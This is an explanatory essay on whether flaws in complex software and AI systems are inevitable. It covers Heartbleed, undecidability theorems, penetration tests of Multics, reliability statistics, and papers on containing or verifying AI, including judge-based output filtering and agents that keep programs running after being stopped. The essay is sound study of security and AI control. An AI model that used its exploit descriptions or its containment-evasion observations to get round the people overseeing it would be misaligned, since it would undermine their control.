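# Is it inevitable that complex systems are broken after release? The argument for software and for learned AI systems

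## What the claim says and what would refute it

Security researchers commonly hold that any complex computer system has flaws at release, and that outsiders will sooner or later find some of them. They call a flaw a vulnerability if it lets someone make a system do what its makers or users meant to prevent. The claim predicts post-release discovery, in which an outsider looking for flaws finds one after release that the maker did not know of. Researchers first made the claim about software that programmers write line by line, and some now extend it to AI systems that learn their behaviour from data. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "inevitable" means, and also on what counts as a flaw.

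### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free code library that web servers, mail servers and many other programs use to encrypt their connections. Version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012, added a small feature called the heartbeat, which lets a computer at one end of a connection check that the other end is still responding. The computer sends a short piece of data and states its length, and the other computer sends the same data back. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, 2014) explains that OpenSSL copied back as many bytes as the stated length without checking that length against the data it had received. An attacker could send one byte, give its length as 65,535, and get back that byte followed by nearly 64 kilobytes of whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. The attacker could repeat this as often as needed.

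That memory often held secrets. Codenomicon, a Finnish security firm and one of the flaw's two finders, attacked its own servers and reported on its page *The Heartbleed Bug* that it had taken encryption keys, passwords and emails without leaving a trace. Durumeric and colleagues estimated that 24% to 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were initially vulnerable, including at least 44 of the top 100.

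Neel Mehta of Google found the Heartbleed flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April. On 7 April OpenSSL (2014) published a fix and a one-paragraph advisory, which attributed the flaw to "a missing bounds check". For the 748 days between the release of the flawed version and Google's message, Heartbleed was a zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the maker does not yet know of it.

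The mistake was ordinary. Robin Seggelmann, who wrote the code, said he had forgotten to validate a variable containing a length, and the colleague who reviewed it also missed the omission, according to the Los Angeles Times' *German engineer who created 'Heartbleed' bug says it was an accident* (2014). *Heartbleed 101* (Carvalho, DeMott and colleagues, 2014) shows that the repair took a few lines, which compare the stated length with the size of the message and discard the message if the two are inconsistent.

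Many people and tools routinely examined OpenSSL, yet nobody caught Heartbleed sooner. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) explains why the usual methods missed it. Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. Most developers choose inputs that users would normally send, and the heartbeat worked correctly on those. Fuzzing is automatic testing that runs a program on very many generated inputs and checks for crashes. The tester does not need to know the right answers, and so can try far more inputs. But a program that reads too much memory usually carries on running, so an ordinary fuzzer would not have detected the bug. Tools that analyse source code without running it failed to track the data through several layers of OpenSSL's complicated code.

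### The four links

Heartbleed ended in a post-release discovery because four conditions held together:

- The flaw existed when OpenSSL released the code.
- OpenSSL's developers missed it.
- An attacker could reach it in real use.
- An outsider found it before the developers did.

Post-release discovery is inevitable only if all four conditions always hold, so a case where even one fails is a counterexample. It is easy to see how each might have failed here.

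The flaw in OpenSSL's heartbeat code did not have to exist, because a programmer could implement encrypted connections and heartbeats without leaving out the check. OpenSSL's older branches, 0.9.8 and 1.0.0, lacked the heartbeat code and therefore the flaw. Durumeric and colleagues found that other encryption libraries, including GnuTLS and NSS, either rejected the malformed request or did not support heartbeats.

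The developers' oversight was avoidable too. Wheeler argues that thorough negative testing, which feeds a program inputs it should reject, would have exposed Heartbleed immediately, and lists it among the cheaper remedies. A year after the disclosure, the journalist and security researcher Böck (2015), in *How Heartbleed could've been found*, tried fuzzing the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. Böck added a memory checker, which makes a program crash whenever it reads outside the memory allocated to it, and let the fuzzer alter the first message of a connection. The fuzzer found Heartbleed after about six hours on one machine. Böck tried not to use any knowledge of the flaw, though it is hard to be sure how far anyone can do that, and conceded that the fuzzer was barely known in early 2014 and probably not yet able to find the flaw. So the experiment is good evidence that OpenSSL's developers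 could have found the flaw in principle, but weaker evidence that they could easily have found it before Google did.

Whether attackers could reach the fault in OpenSSL's heartbeat feature depended on a default setting. OpenSSL shipped with the feature on, though hardly anyone used it, and a vulnerable server would answer a heartbeat request before the client had proved its identity. If administrators rebuilt the library without the feature, attackers could not exploit the fault, even though the program was made from the same faulty source code.

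Wheeler notes that only one person was working on OpenSSL full-time when the Heartbleed flaw became public. The security writer Schneier points out in *The Human Side of Heartbleed* that thousands of large companies used the library and none took the time to review the code after its release. More money or attention might have changed who found the flaw first. Google and Codenomicon may not have been the first outsiders to find it, either. Schneier was sure that the US National Security Agency had known in advance, which the US government denied. Durumeric and colleagues searched network traffic recorded at four sites and found no attacks before the disclosure, then attempts from almost 700 sources afterwards, the first within a day. Their records make widespread early use unlikely but cannot rule out a few targeted attacks. Which outsider finds a flaw first doesn't affect the claim about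 inevitability, but it greatly affects the damage, because researchers, unlike criminals, normally warn the maker.

A complex system may contain many flaws, and post-release discovery requires only one that meets all four conditions. A counterexample is therefore a system in which every flaw has at least one broken link, though not necessarily the same one. Developers may catch one flaw before release, while attackers may be unable to reach another. Showing that OpenSSL could have avoided Heartbleed does not show that it could have avoided every such discovery. Schneier predicted that more Heartbleeds exist, because the software in everyday use contains "thousands of mistakes".

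Suppose a system has *n* flaws at release, and each independently has the same small chance *p* of meeting the other three conditions. The chance of at least one post-release discovery is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is more than 99% for a system with 500 flaws and 63% for one with 100. These figures are only illustrative, because real flaws are not independent, and a method that finds one often finds others like it. They do suggest that a maker who removes four out of five flaws may still expect a discovery after release, and that the chance falls to zero only if no flaws remain or if none of the remaining flaws can meet the other three conditions.

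### Three strengths of "inevitable"

People who call post-release discovery inevitable may mean that it is logically necessary, that it is practically certain at any cost a maker could afford, or only that it usually happens. Evidence against one of these claims may not count against the others.

If the claim is one of logical necessity, every complex system must be broken after release, however much its makers spend. Read literally, that is false, because outsiders may never look for flaws. A complicated payroll program that nobody attacks can be retired with all its flaws undiscovered. The version worth arguing about is that every complex system must contain a reachable flaw that its makers cannot find. One counterexample would refute this, however much it cost and even if no one ever built another. But it would have to come with an argument that the system has no such flaw, since a lack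 of reports may only mean that nobody has noticed the flaw, as with OpenSSL throughout 2013.

Some well-known statements of the claim assert something weaker than this. In *SoK*, a survey of the guarantees that different security methods offer, Böhme (2024) compares "this system is secure" with "all swans are white". A single counterexample refutes either statement, but no number of favourable observations confirms it. Böhme concludes that there is always a possibility that a successful attack exists. That may well be right, but it is a conclusion about what anyone can know. A system could be free of flaws even if nobody could show that it was.

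If it is practically certain that complex systems are broken after release, a flawless system might still be possible, but nobody could build one with the money, time and skill that makers really have. To refute this claim, organisations would have to repeatedly build a kind of system, at prices they willingly pay, that stays unbroken for years while capable people try hard to break it. A single success on an extravagant budget would not be enough. Anyone who makes the claim should also name a period and a level of effort by the attackers, because otherwise its defenders can always reply that the flaw will turn up next year, and no observation could refute it. Whether the claim holds may also change with the tools available. By Böck's account, a search that was awkward in early 2014 took only hours a year later.

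The mildest reading, that complex systems are usually found to be broken after release, allows for individual exceptions. Only a count could refute it, by showing that outsiders found nothing wrong with most of the complex systems that had been seriously examined. Systems without that scrutiny would have to be excluded, because their flaws could have gone unnoticed. Heartbleed is consistent with all three readings but establishes none of them. As a single, famous case, it is a poor guide to how often flaws are discovered after release.

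### Specifications, proofs and learned systems

All of this assumes that people can recognize a flaw. To do so, they need a specification, which is a precise statement of what a system must and must not do, or at least a shared expectation that serves the same purpose. In the case of Heartbleed, the code violated a written rule. *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012), the standard for the heartbeat, requires that a message whose stated length is too large "MUST be discarded silently". Seggelmann, the standard's first author, also wrote the faulty code.

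Heartbleed would still have been a vulnerability if the standard had not contained that sentence, because everyone who ran a server expected it to keep its private keys secret, whether or not anyone had written that down. The CVE Program maintains the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability partly as something that allows the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". In reliability engineering, Avizienis, Laprie and Randell similarly count it as a failure in *Dependability and its Threats* when a system departs from its specification, or when it follows a specification that described its purpose inadequately.

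The point matters most for formal verification, the one method that aims to show that flaws are absent. Testing cannot show this for programs of any real size. Wheeler calculates that even a program that only adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and that one processor would need about 1.35 × 10^22 years to try them all. Formal verification reasons about the program instead of running it, and produces a computer-checked proof that the system meets its specification on every input the proof covers. For the heartbeat, a suitable theorem would be that every reply contains only data that the sender supplied, apart from some random padding. An attempt to prove this for the faulty code would have failed, and the failure would have revealed the missing check. Teams have completed proofs of this general kind for real software, including seL4, the core of an operating system, and CompCert,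 a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor).

Any such proof establishes only what its theorem states. If the specification had required only that the server return the data in every *valid* request, the faulty code would have satisfied it, and the proof would have gone through with Heartbleed in place. A proof also takes some things for granted, such as correct hardware, start-up code or compiler. If one of these proof assumptions is false, the running system may misbehave even though the reasoning contains no error. Whether a verified system counts as a counterexample to the claim therefore depends on how fully the theorem captures what people expect from the system, and on how safe the assumptions are.

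Learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules written by programmers, are harder to specify. With Heartbleed, an engineer could point to the missing comparison and to the sentence in the standard that called for it. With a system trained to recognise road signs, an engineer can usually do neither. Its makers want it to recognise a stop sign, but nobody has written down, for every possible arrangement of pixels, whether the picture shows one. Its mistakes on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a learned system get them wrong, still count as flaws because people looking at the picture agree on the right answer. For a chatbot that answers questions on medicine or chemistry, people may disagree about which questions it should refuse, and then they will also disagree about whether a given answer is a flaw. Its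 makers can write down narrower rules, for instance that changing a few words in a question must not change the decision to refuse, and can try to prove that the system obeys them. For learned systems, a large part of the argument over inevitability depends on how much such rules can capture of what users and makers care about.

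## Undecidability: what the theorems rule out, from 1936 to their use on AI

People who think flaws are logically necessary often appeal to computability theory, the study of what a computer could work out given unlimited time and memory. Whether a program is free of vulnerabilities is undecidable, which means that no single method answers the question correctly for every program. It doesn't follow that makers are bound to miss some flaws.

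### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could always do this correctly. It could then be built into a program *q*, which takes the text of any program *p* and uses the checker to determine whether *p* would stop when given its own text. If so, *q* loops forever; otherwise, it stops. Given its own text, *q* would stop if and only if it did not stop. This is a contradiction, so no such checker can exist.

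Textbooks usually credit this result to Turing's *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) points out that Turing's paper contains neither the halting problem nor this proof, and that its machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. Turing proved that no machine can determine, for every machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol. The halting problem is nearly the same, because a programmer can make any program print a special symbol just before it stops. Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Davis named the halting problem in 1958.

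### Rice's theorem, step by step

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. In modern terms, Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can determine for every program whether it has the property. The theorem covers "never outputs the server's private key", but not "has more than 100 lines", which is a fact about the program's text and easy to check.

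To see why, suppose that a leak checker could take any program and say correctly whether it outputs the key on at least one input. Take any program *a* and any input *i*, and write this new program:

```
t(x):
    run a on input i, and discard its output
    return the private key
```

1. If *a* halts on *i*, then *t* reaches its second line and returns the key, whatever *x* is. So *t* leaks.
2. If *a* runs for ever on *i*, then *t* never reaches its second line and outputs nothing. So *t* does not leak.
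3. The leak checker therefore answers "leaks" exactly when *a* halts on *i*.
4. Nobody has to run *t* to get this answer. Writing *t* is easy, and the checker always finishes, so together they would solve the halting problem for every *a* and *i*. Since that is impossible, the leak checker cannot exist.

The same construction works for any other property that Rice's theorem covers. Choose a program *b* that differs from an endless loop without output in whether it has the property, and let *t* run *a* on *i* and then do whatever *b* does. If *a* halts, *t* behaves like *b*, and otherwise it behaves like the endless loop. A checker for the property could again be used to determine whether *a* halts.

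Suppose, for example, that *a* goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that there is no such number, so *t* leaks if and only if the conjecture is false. A perfect leak checker would therefore settle the conjecture, and many other mathematical questions, by examining a few lines of code. But a proof of the conjecture would also prove this particular *t* safe.

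Attackers have one advantage, which is that anyone who tries more and more inputs for longer and longer will eventually find a leak if the program has one. No comparable procedure confirms every safe program. For any sound set of axioms whose proofs a computer can check, some safe programs have no proof of safety. Otherwise a computer could search for a leak and a proof side by side, and one search would always succeed, which would give us the impossible checker. This is the closest the theorems come to supporting the claim of inevitability. But a safe program without a proof is still safe, and its makers can write a different program that does the same job and is easier to prove safe.

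### Access rights and viruses

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, brought undecidability into computer security. They modelled an operating system's permissions as a table with a row for each user or running program, a column for each object such as a file, and a list of rights in each cell. Simple commands change the table, such as one that checks that a user owns a file and then gives someone else the right to read it. A user about to share a file would like to know whether that right could later spread to somebody unauthorised. Harrison and colleagues therefore asked whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, could enter a given right in a cell that lacked it.

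Harrison and colleagues proved that no method answers this question for every set of commands and every starting table. The commands contain no loops, but a sequence of them can imitate any Turing machine, the simple device with a paper tape that Turing used to define computation. Each row stands for one square of the tape, and ownership links the squares in order. Other rights record the symbol on each square, the machine's position and its current state. Each command carries out one step of the machine, creating a new row when the machine needs more tape. A particular right then appears in the table if and only if the machine reaches its final state, so a method that answered the question would also solve the halting problem. They added that for some fixed sets of commands, no method gives the right answer for every starting table.

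Harrison and colleagues also wrote that the result "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification", who need only look at restricted or individual cases. They gave a method that decides safety for one restricted class, in which each command performs a single operation. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found and corrected an error in their analysis of how hard this case is. Harrison and colleagues admitted that the class was too narrow for real systems. But O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented another system, whose security can be decided in time proportional to its size.

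Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, applied similar reasoning to programs that spread by copying themselves into other programs. Suppose that a scanner recognises every virus and never raises a false alarm. Cohen described a program that runs this scanner on itself and infects other programs only if the scanner reports that it is not a virus, so the scanner is wrong either way. Cohen added that for any particular virus there is a scanner that can detect it, and for any particular scanner there is a virus that can get past it. The second point matters in practice because virus writers can often get a copy of the scanner and adjust their program until it passes.

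A virus that fools a scanner may still be unable to infect a computer. According to Cohen's analysis, a virus cannot spread between users who share nothing, or on a system that can display the files it receives but never run them. Most people would find such systems too limited. In 1983 Cohen ran five trials of a virus on a shared Unix computer, and each time gained full control in under an hour. The virus exploited no programming errors and spread through sharing that the system allowed. The trials are evidence about the risks of sharing programs freely, but they provide little evidence about whether programmers must make mistakes.

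### One method for all programs, or one proof for one program

The theorems show that every checker fails on some program. They don't show that every complex program contains a flaw, which they would have to do to make flaws inevitable. They also don't show that some program defeats every checker. Any one program either leaks or does not, so a "checker" that always answers "leaks" or one that always answers "does not leak" will be right about it. The difficulty is finding out which one is right, and people can use any mathematics they like to do so.

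Turing had already drawn this distinction. His paper describes a sequence that records, for each machine in turn, whether it goes on printing digits for ever. He wrote that it might be possible to calculate as many terms of the sequence as anyone liked, "but not by a uniform process". Rice made a similar concession: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

Programmers also choose which program to write. They can develop the code with a proof in mind, and the team behind the operating-system core seL4 produced such a proof for that one program. They can use a restricted language, such as one that limits the size of every input and the number of times each loop may repeat. Every question about the behaviour of such a program is decidable in principle, because it has finitely many possible inputs and every run ends. Or they can write in an ordinary language and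 use a checker that rejects whatever it cannot prove safe.

Here is a small example of such a checker. Suppose a program has a buffer, a stretch of memory with 16 positions numbered 0 to 15, and must never read outside it. For each variable, the checker works out a range that is certain to contain the variable's value, and it accepts a read only if the whole range lies between 0 and 15. Consider three programs that each take one byte of input, *n*, which can be anything from 0 to 255:

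```
unchecked:   return buffer[n]

checked:     if n <= 15: return buffer[n]
             otherwise:  return 0

remainder:   k = n / 16, rounded down
             return buffer[n - 16*k]
```

The checker rejects the unchecked program, since *n* may be as large as 255. The missing check is essentially the mistake behind Heartbleed. The checker accepts the checked program, because *n* must lie between 0 and 15 wherever the read happens. The third program is also safe, because *n* − 16*k* is the remainder of *n* divided by 16 and so never exceeds 15. But the checker treats each variable separately. It gives *k* the range 0 to 15, 16*k* the range 0 to 240, and the difference the range −240 to 255, so it rejects the program.

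If a program contains a loop, the checker assumes that every variable the loop changes could have any value, so it never has to work out whether the loop ends, and the checker itself always finishes. As long as its rules for calculating ranges are correct, every program it accepts is free of bad reads. Rice's theorem doesn't apply, because a rejection means only that the checker found no proof. A similar checker for leaks would reject the Goldbach program because it contains a line that returns the key, even if the program never reaches that line.

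The checker also rejects some safe programs, and how much this matters depends on which ones. The remainder program would pass if it were rewritten to use the language's built-in remainder operation, whose result the checker knows to be between 0 and 15. Harrison and colleagues gave a real example from the design of programming languages, where no method can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, meaning that some text can be read in two ways. A standard test nevertheless certifies many grammars as unambiguous and leaves the rest undecided, and most programming languages have grammars that pass. Harrison and colleagues thought that an equally useful test for access rights would be very difficult to find. Cohen was more pessimistic about caution in general, and expected a system that blocks every doubtful exchange of information to become less and less usable until its users share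 nothing. We cannot tell from the theorems which of these outcomes to expect for a given kind of software.

### Finite machines

Real computers have limited memory, unlike Turing's machines, which have unlimited tape. A computer with *M* bits of memory has at most 2^*M* possible states. If a program receives no new input and returns to an earlier state, it will repeat itself forever, so running it for 2^*M* steps shows whether it halts. In this sense every question about a real computer's behaviour is decidable.

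This is little help in practice, because one million bits, about 125 kilobytes, allow 2^1,000,000 states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. Harrison and colleagues likewise found that safety in their model becomes decidable if the system cannot create new rows or columns. But it is then as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and nobody knows an efficient method for all such problems.

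These limits apply to methods that must work for every case. Wheeler's program for adding two 64-bit numbers has too many inputs to test them all, but an engineer can prove a standard adding circuit correct in a few lines by showing that each digit and its carry are right. Whether a real system has a proof of manageable length depends on its design.

### Arguments that nobody can verify AI

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied the halting problem to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than the best human minds, in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021). They imagine a program that runs any given program *T* and then performs an action that harms people. A perfect harm checker would reveal whether *T* halts, so no such checker can exist. The construction is the same as that of program *t*, with harm in place of the leaked key.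 They assume that a superintelligence could run any program and has at least one harmful action available, and conclude that containing it is impossible.

The conclusion of "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" depends on a demanding definition. The paper counts an AI as containable only if some strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act in every other case. A guard that sometimes blocks harmless actions does not meet this definition, so the proof does not rule one out. The proof also relies on a form of containment that works. According to the paper, running the Turing machine *T* harms nobody because it is isolated from the outside world. The paper objects that complete isolation would give up the benefits of superintelligence. It also dismisses formal verification because that method suits only narrow classes of programs, while a superintelligence would take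 the state of the world as its input. The paper may be right about how hard containment would be, but neither objection follows from the halting problem.

An example that Alfonseca and colleagues used in 2016 now counts against their argument. A "busy beaver" is a Turing machine that writes the most symbols before halting, among all machines with the same number of internal states. They reported that about 40 five-state machines seemed never to halt, though nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved which five-state machines halt, using a computer-checked proof, but there is still no method that works for machines of every size.

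Gumbau Mezquita (2026) states the limit more carefully in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*: no algorithm for certifying that a highly expressive AI is safe can be infallible, complete and tractable at once. The limit also applies to finite hardware if the algorithm must handle machines of every size. It rules out only the combination of all three properties. The range checker above, for example, is infallible and fast, but not complete.

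Hasan (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so a long random string has high complexity. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and the policy it must obey as one string *x*. The theorem is that, for any sound formal system and any large enough number *n*, the formal system cannot prove for any *x* that "*x* complies with the policy and has complexity above *n*". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of these and then output *x*. The complexity of *x* would then be below *n*, contradicting the statement just proved.

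Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity. This doesn't follow, because the theorem may only rule out proving that a case *x* is complex, and showing that *x* complies doesn't require proving that. For example, if a policy forbids a self-driving car from choosing a speed above 50 km/h, and *x* contains a million random bits of sensor data and a chosen speed of 40 km/h, one comparison proves compliance, however complex the data. Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof of compliance to each output. That may be good engineering, but the theorem provides little reason for it.

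### Networks that halt and agents that may not

Melo, Máximo and colleagues draw a more hopeful lesson from Rice's theorem in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), published in revised form as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They stress that the theorem concerns *arbitrary* AI systems, and argue that developers should instead build systems from parts with proven properties.

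A single pass through an ordinary neural network always halts, because the network performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, layer by layer. If the input is *L* bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^*L* inputs, so undecidability doesn't prevent us from verifying a single pass. The computation required is still a serious obstacle, since even simple properties of networks are hard to check in the worst case.

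This changes when the network runs in a loop. A language model produces one token, a word or part of a word, with each pass, adds it to the text, and runs again until it produces an end marker. It may never produce one, so developers set a maximum length. An agent has a second loop around the first, in which the model calls a tool, such as a web search or a code interpreter, receives the result as new input, and continues until it signals that the task is done. It may also save notes to files and read them later, so the network's size no longer limits its memory. An agent that can write and run code can run any program, including *t*. If it has unlimited storage and no time limit, the halting problem applies to it in full.

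Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a fixed number of steps. They also claim that guaranteed halting makes a system's other properties decidable, which is too strong. Rice had already shown that the theorem survives even if we consider only programs that always finish. This one, for example, always does:

```
u(x):
    run a on input i for at most x steps
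    if a has halted: return the private key
    otherwise:       return 0
```

It leaks on some *x* if and only if *a* halts on *i*, so no method can detect every leak of this kind. A fixed limit on the number of steps solves the problem, because a program that stops after, say, a million steps can read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases. But any limit that allows useful work would leave far too many cases to check one by one. Stopping the agent also might not stop a program it had already started on another computer.

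Melo and colleagues also suggest a way to avoid checking the model. A separate program, the judge, examines each output, and the system substitutes a harmless default for any output that fails. If the judge always halts and the default is acceptable, every output of the combined system passes the judge's test, however badly the model behaves. As with the range checker, the system loses some usefulness, because the default may be a poor answer. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge, which needs a precise specification of acceptable behaviour. For an agent, that specification would have to cover whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look harmless can do damage together.

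## What testing could show, 1970–1996

The undecidability theorems do not prevent makers from proving particular programs safe, but in the 1970s nearly all makers relied on testing. Some owners had experts attack a system as an intruder would. Others ran their systems under ordinary conditions and counted the failures. Both kinds of test uncovered many flaws, but neither could show that a large system had none left.

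### Tiger teams and repairs

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, or none, to share the same computers. Many would write their own programs, so the operating system had to keep a hostile programmer away from other users' data. A panel of specialists studied whether existing systems could do this. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) summarised the panel's bleak findings.

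The panel relied partly on the record of "tiger teams", groups of programmers who tested a system by trying to break into it. Every team the panel knew of had succeeded. After one such break-in, the user and the manufacturer of a large system made more than 250 changes to its operating system. The repairs and the tests that followed took 10 to 15 person-years. A second break-in then took less than one person-week.

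Anderson estimated what four policies would cost the owner of a system, and how much an attacker would then have to spend to break in:

| The owner's policy | Cost to the owner | Cost of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the system as it is | nothing | $3,000 |
| Repair the known flaws | $500,000 | $8,000 |
| Rewrite selected parts | $1.5–2.5 million | $100,000–250,000 |
| Redesign and rewrite everything | $10 million | blocked |

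On these figures, repairing the known flaws would cost an owner $100 for every dollar it added to an attacker's costs. The panel called such patching "futile" as a way to keep users with different clearances apart.

The panel reasoned that a tiger team's findings depend on its members' skill and experience and don't show how many flaws they missed. Even if a team had failed to break in, the panel would have concluded only that the system's security was unknown. Repairs and updates can also add flaws. In the report's second volume, Anderson noted that so much of a typical operating system ran with full privileges that the manufacturer's next update might well create a new security problem.

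The panel therefore recommended starting again with a "security kernel" that would check every attempt by a program to reach data. The kernel would have to resist tampering and be small enough for people to analyse completely. Honeywell's GCOS III and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, much too many for that. "Blocked" in the table was a forecast, since the Air Force had not yet built such a kernel.

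The tiger teams' record is good evidence about the operating systems of the time. But according to Anderson, the designers of those systems had planned for accidents and had never seriously considered deliberate attack, so the systems' failure doesn't tell us much about systems whose designers had considered it.

### Multics

Multics was a harder target. This time-sharing system was conceived in 1965 to serve many users with conflicting interests, and security was one of its main goals from the start. Honeywell, which sold Multics, at first declined the Air Force's offer to pay for improvements because it considered the system secure enough. In *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell, described how they had broken into it. They reprinted the report with a commentary in *Thirty Years Later* (2002).

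Karger and Schell worked on the problem part-time and aimed to find one vulnerability each in the hardware, the software and the operating procedures. They found three in the software, one of which involved pointers, values that give an address in memory. A user's program could ask the privileged core of Multics to store a result at an address the program chose, and the core first checked that the user was allowed to write there. Karger and Schell built a pointer with a modifier that changed it each time the computer followed it. The pointer led to a permitted address during the check, then to a forbidden one when the core followed it again to store the result. MIT, which ran one of the systems, had independently closed this gap by rejecting all pointers with such modifiers. Karger and Schell pointed out that this fix stopped the particular trick but left the general problem of checking what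 users supply.

Another flaw came from two design changes that had each seemed harmless. To save time, the designers let a privileged error-handling routine run among users' programs, outside the protected core. They also let users change a register, a small store inside the processor, although some privileged code assumed the register always pointed to a safe area of memory. The designers never finished searching for code that made this assumption. Karger and Schell guessed that the search had missed something, and found the assumption in the error-handling routine. They could make the routine overwrite protected memory by pointing the register elsewhere.

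To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program that ran in the background for 1,100 hours over a year. Once a minute it tried one of 22 operations to see whether the processor's protections still worked. No component failed. But while experimenting with the program, they noticed a rare sequence of instructions that made the processor skip its check on access rights. Honeywell indicated that its engineers had introduced the error while modifying the machine at MIT, and had then made the same modification everywhere else.

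The break-ins took at most 257 person-hours and $1,560 of computer time. Those totals include forging a user's identity, copying the file of encrypted passwords and planting a hidden way back in. Karger and Schell found each of the three software flaws in an hour or less because they knew the system well and could read its source code.

Honeywell's next machine, the 6180, used hardware to enforce some protections that the older one had imitated in software, which stopped the software attacks. Karger and Schell looked at it briefly and found new flaws. They needed less than five person-hours to find, confirm and exploit one of them, and in September 1973 they used it to send an unauthorised message to the operator's console at Honeywell's own plant. Honeywell didn't identify the cause until the following March. At MIT, Saltzer (1974) circulated *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*,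 which covered reported problems that MIT had yet to fix.

Multics still had flaws that two capable people could find with little effort, even though its designers cared about security. But Karger and Schell found essentially no buffer overflows in the published history of its security problems. A buffer overflow is an error in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. By 2002, these errors were among the most common ways into other systems. Karger and Schell credited their absence to the programming language PL/I, which cuts data to fit the space available, and to several hardware features. This is evidence that designers can nearly eliminate a class of flaws that testers would otherwise have to find one at a time.

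The Air Force also helped start a project to rebuild Multics around a security kernel, but ordered an end to its computer security work in August 1976. Nobody found out whether the panel's remedy would have worked for Multics. Break-in tests remained useful. Hebbard, Fishman and colleagues described another successful attack on a large time-sharing system in *A Penetration Analysis of the Michigan Terminal System*, and considered such tests a cost-effective tool to use until new designs arrived.

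### From absence to rarity

Karger and Schell wrote that a tiger team can reveal vulnerabilities but "cannot prove their non-existence". Around 1970, the Dutch computer scientist Dijkstra had made the same point about testing in general, saying that it can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

Dijkstra's remark does not rule out using tests to show that failures are rare. Engineers estimate the failure rate by running a program on the same mix of inputs it would get in ordinary use. If the program fails at random, on average λ times per hour, the chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is e^(−λ*t*). A program that fails once in 1,000 hours on average has a 37% chance of running for 1,000 hours without failing, so one failure-free run of that length is weak evidence that a program fails less often than that.

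In 1984 Adams, a researcher at IBM, analysed faults in the company's large products, which ran at so many sites that even very rare faults came to light. About a third of the faults were so rare that a single installation would encounter each of them only about once in 5,000 years. Across a thousand installations, each would appear about once every five years. Most of the trouble came from a small number of common faults, which customers met early on. Because repairs sometimes introduced new errors, Adams concluded that, once a program had been in use for long enough, the typical customer should usually wait until a fault caused trouble before installing the repair.

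### What a run without failures is worth

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours, which prompted them to study what level of reliability anyone could demonstrate. Airliners had begun to depend on software for flight control. According to *Design for Validation*, an official at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, although it had certified the aircraft.

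According to Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), a program that has run for *t* hours without failing has about an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing, if nothing else is known about its reliability.

One way to derive the rule is to treat every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible before the test. A program with rate λ has a chance e^(−λ*t*) of passing, so after a successful test the plausibility of each rate is proportional to e^(−λ*t*). High rates are now much less plausible than low ones. The chance of surviving another *s* hours is the average of e^(−λ*s*) over all rates, weighted by these plausibilities:

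∫ e^(−λ(*t*+*s*)) dλ ÷ ∫ e^(−λ*t*) dλ = 1/(*t*+*s*) ÷ 1/*t* = *t*/(*t*+*s*)

Both integrals run from zero to infinity. If *s* equals *t*, the answer is one half.

A program that just meets the target of one failure in a billion hours has a 37% chance of running that long without failing. By the rule, testers could give a program even odds of doing so only after a billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 114,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would shorten the test to 114 years. A more realistic test, with one copy running for a year without failing, would justify even odds of surviving a second year, but only about a 1 in 114,000 chance of surviving a billion hours.

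The rule assumes no prior knowledge of the program's reliability. Someone with good reason to think the program has no faults could be much more confident after the same test, but that reason would have to come from something other than testing, such as a proof or the program's simplicity. Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice, and concluded that combining them would let engineers demonstrate higher reliability, but still not enough.

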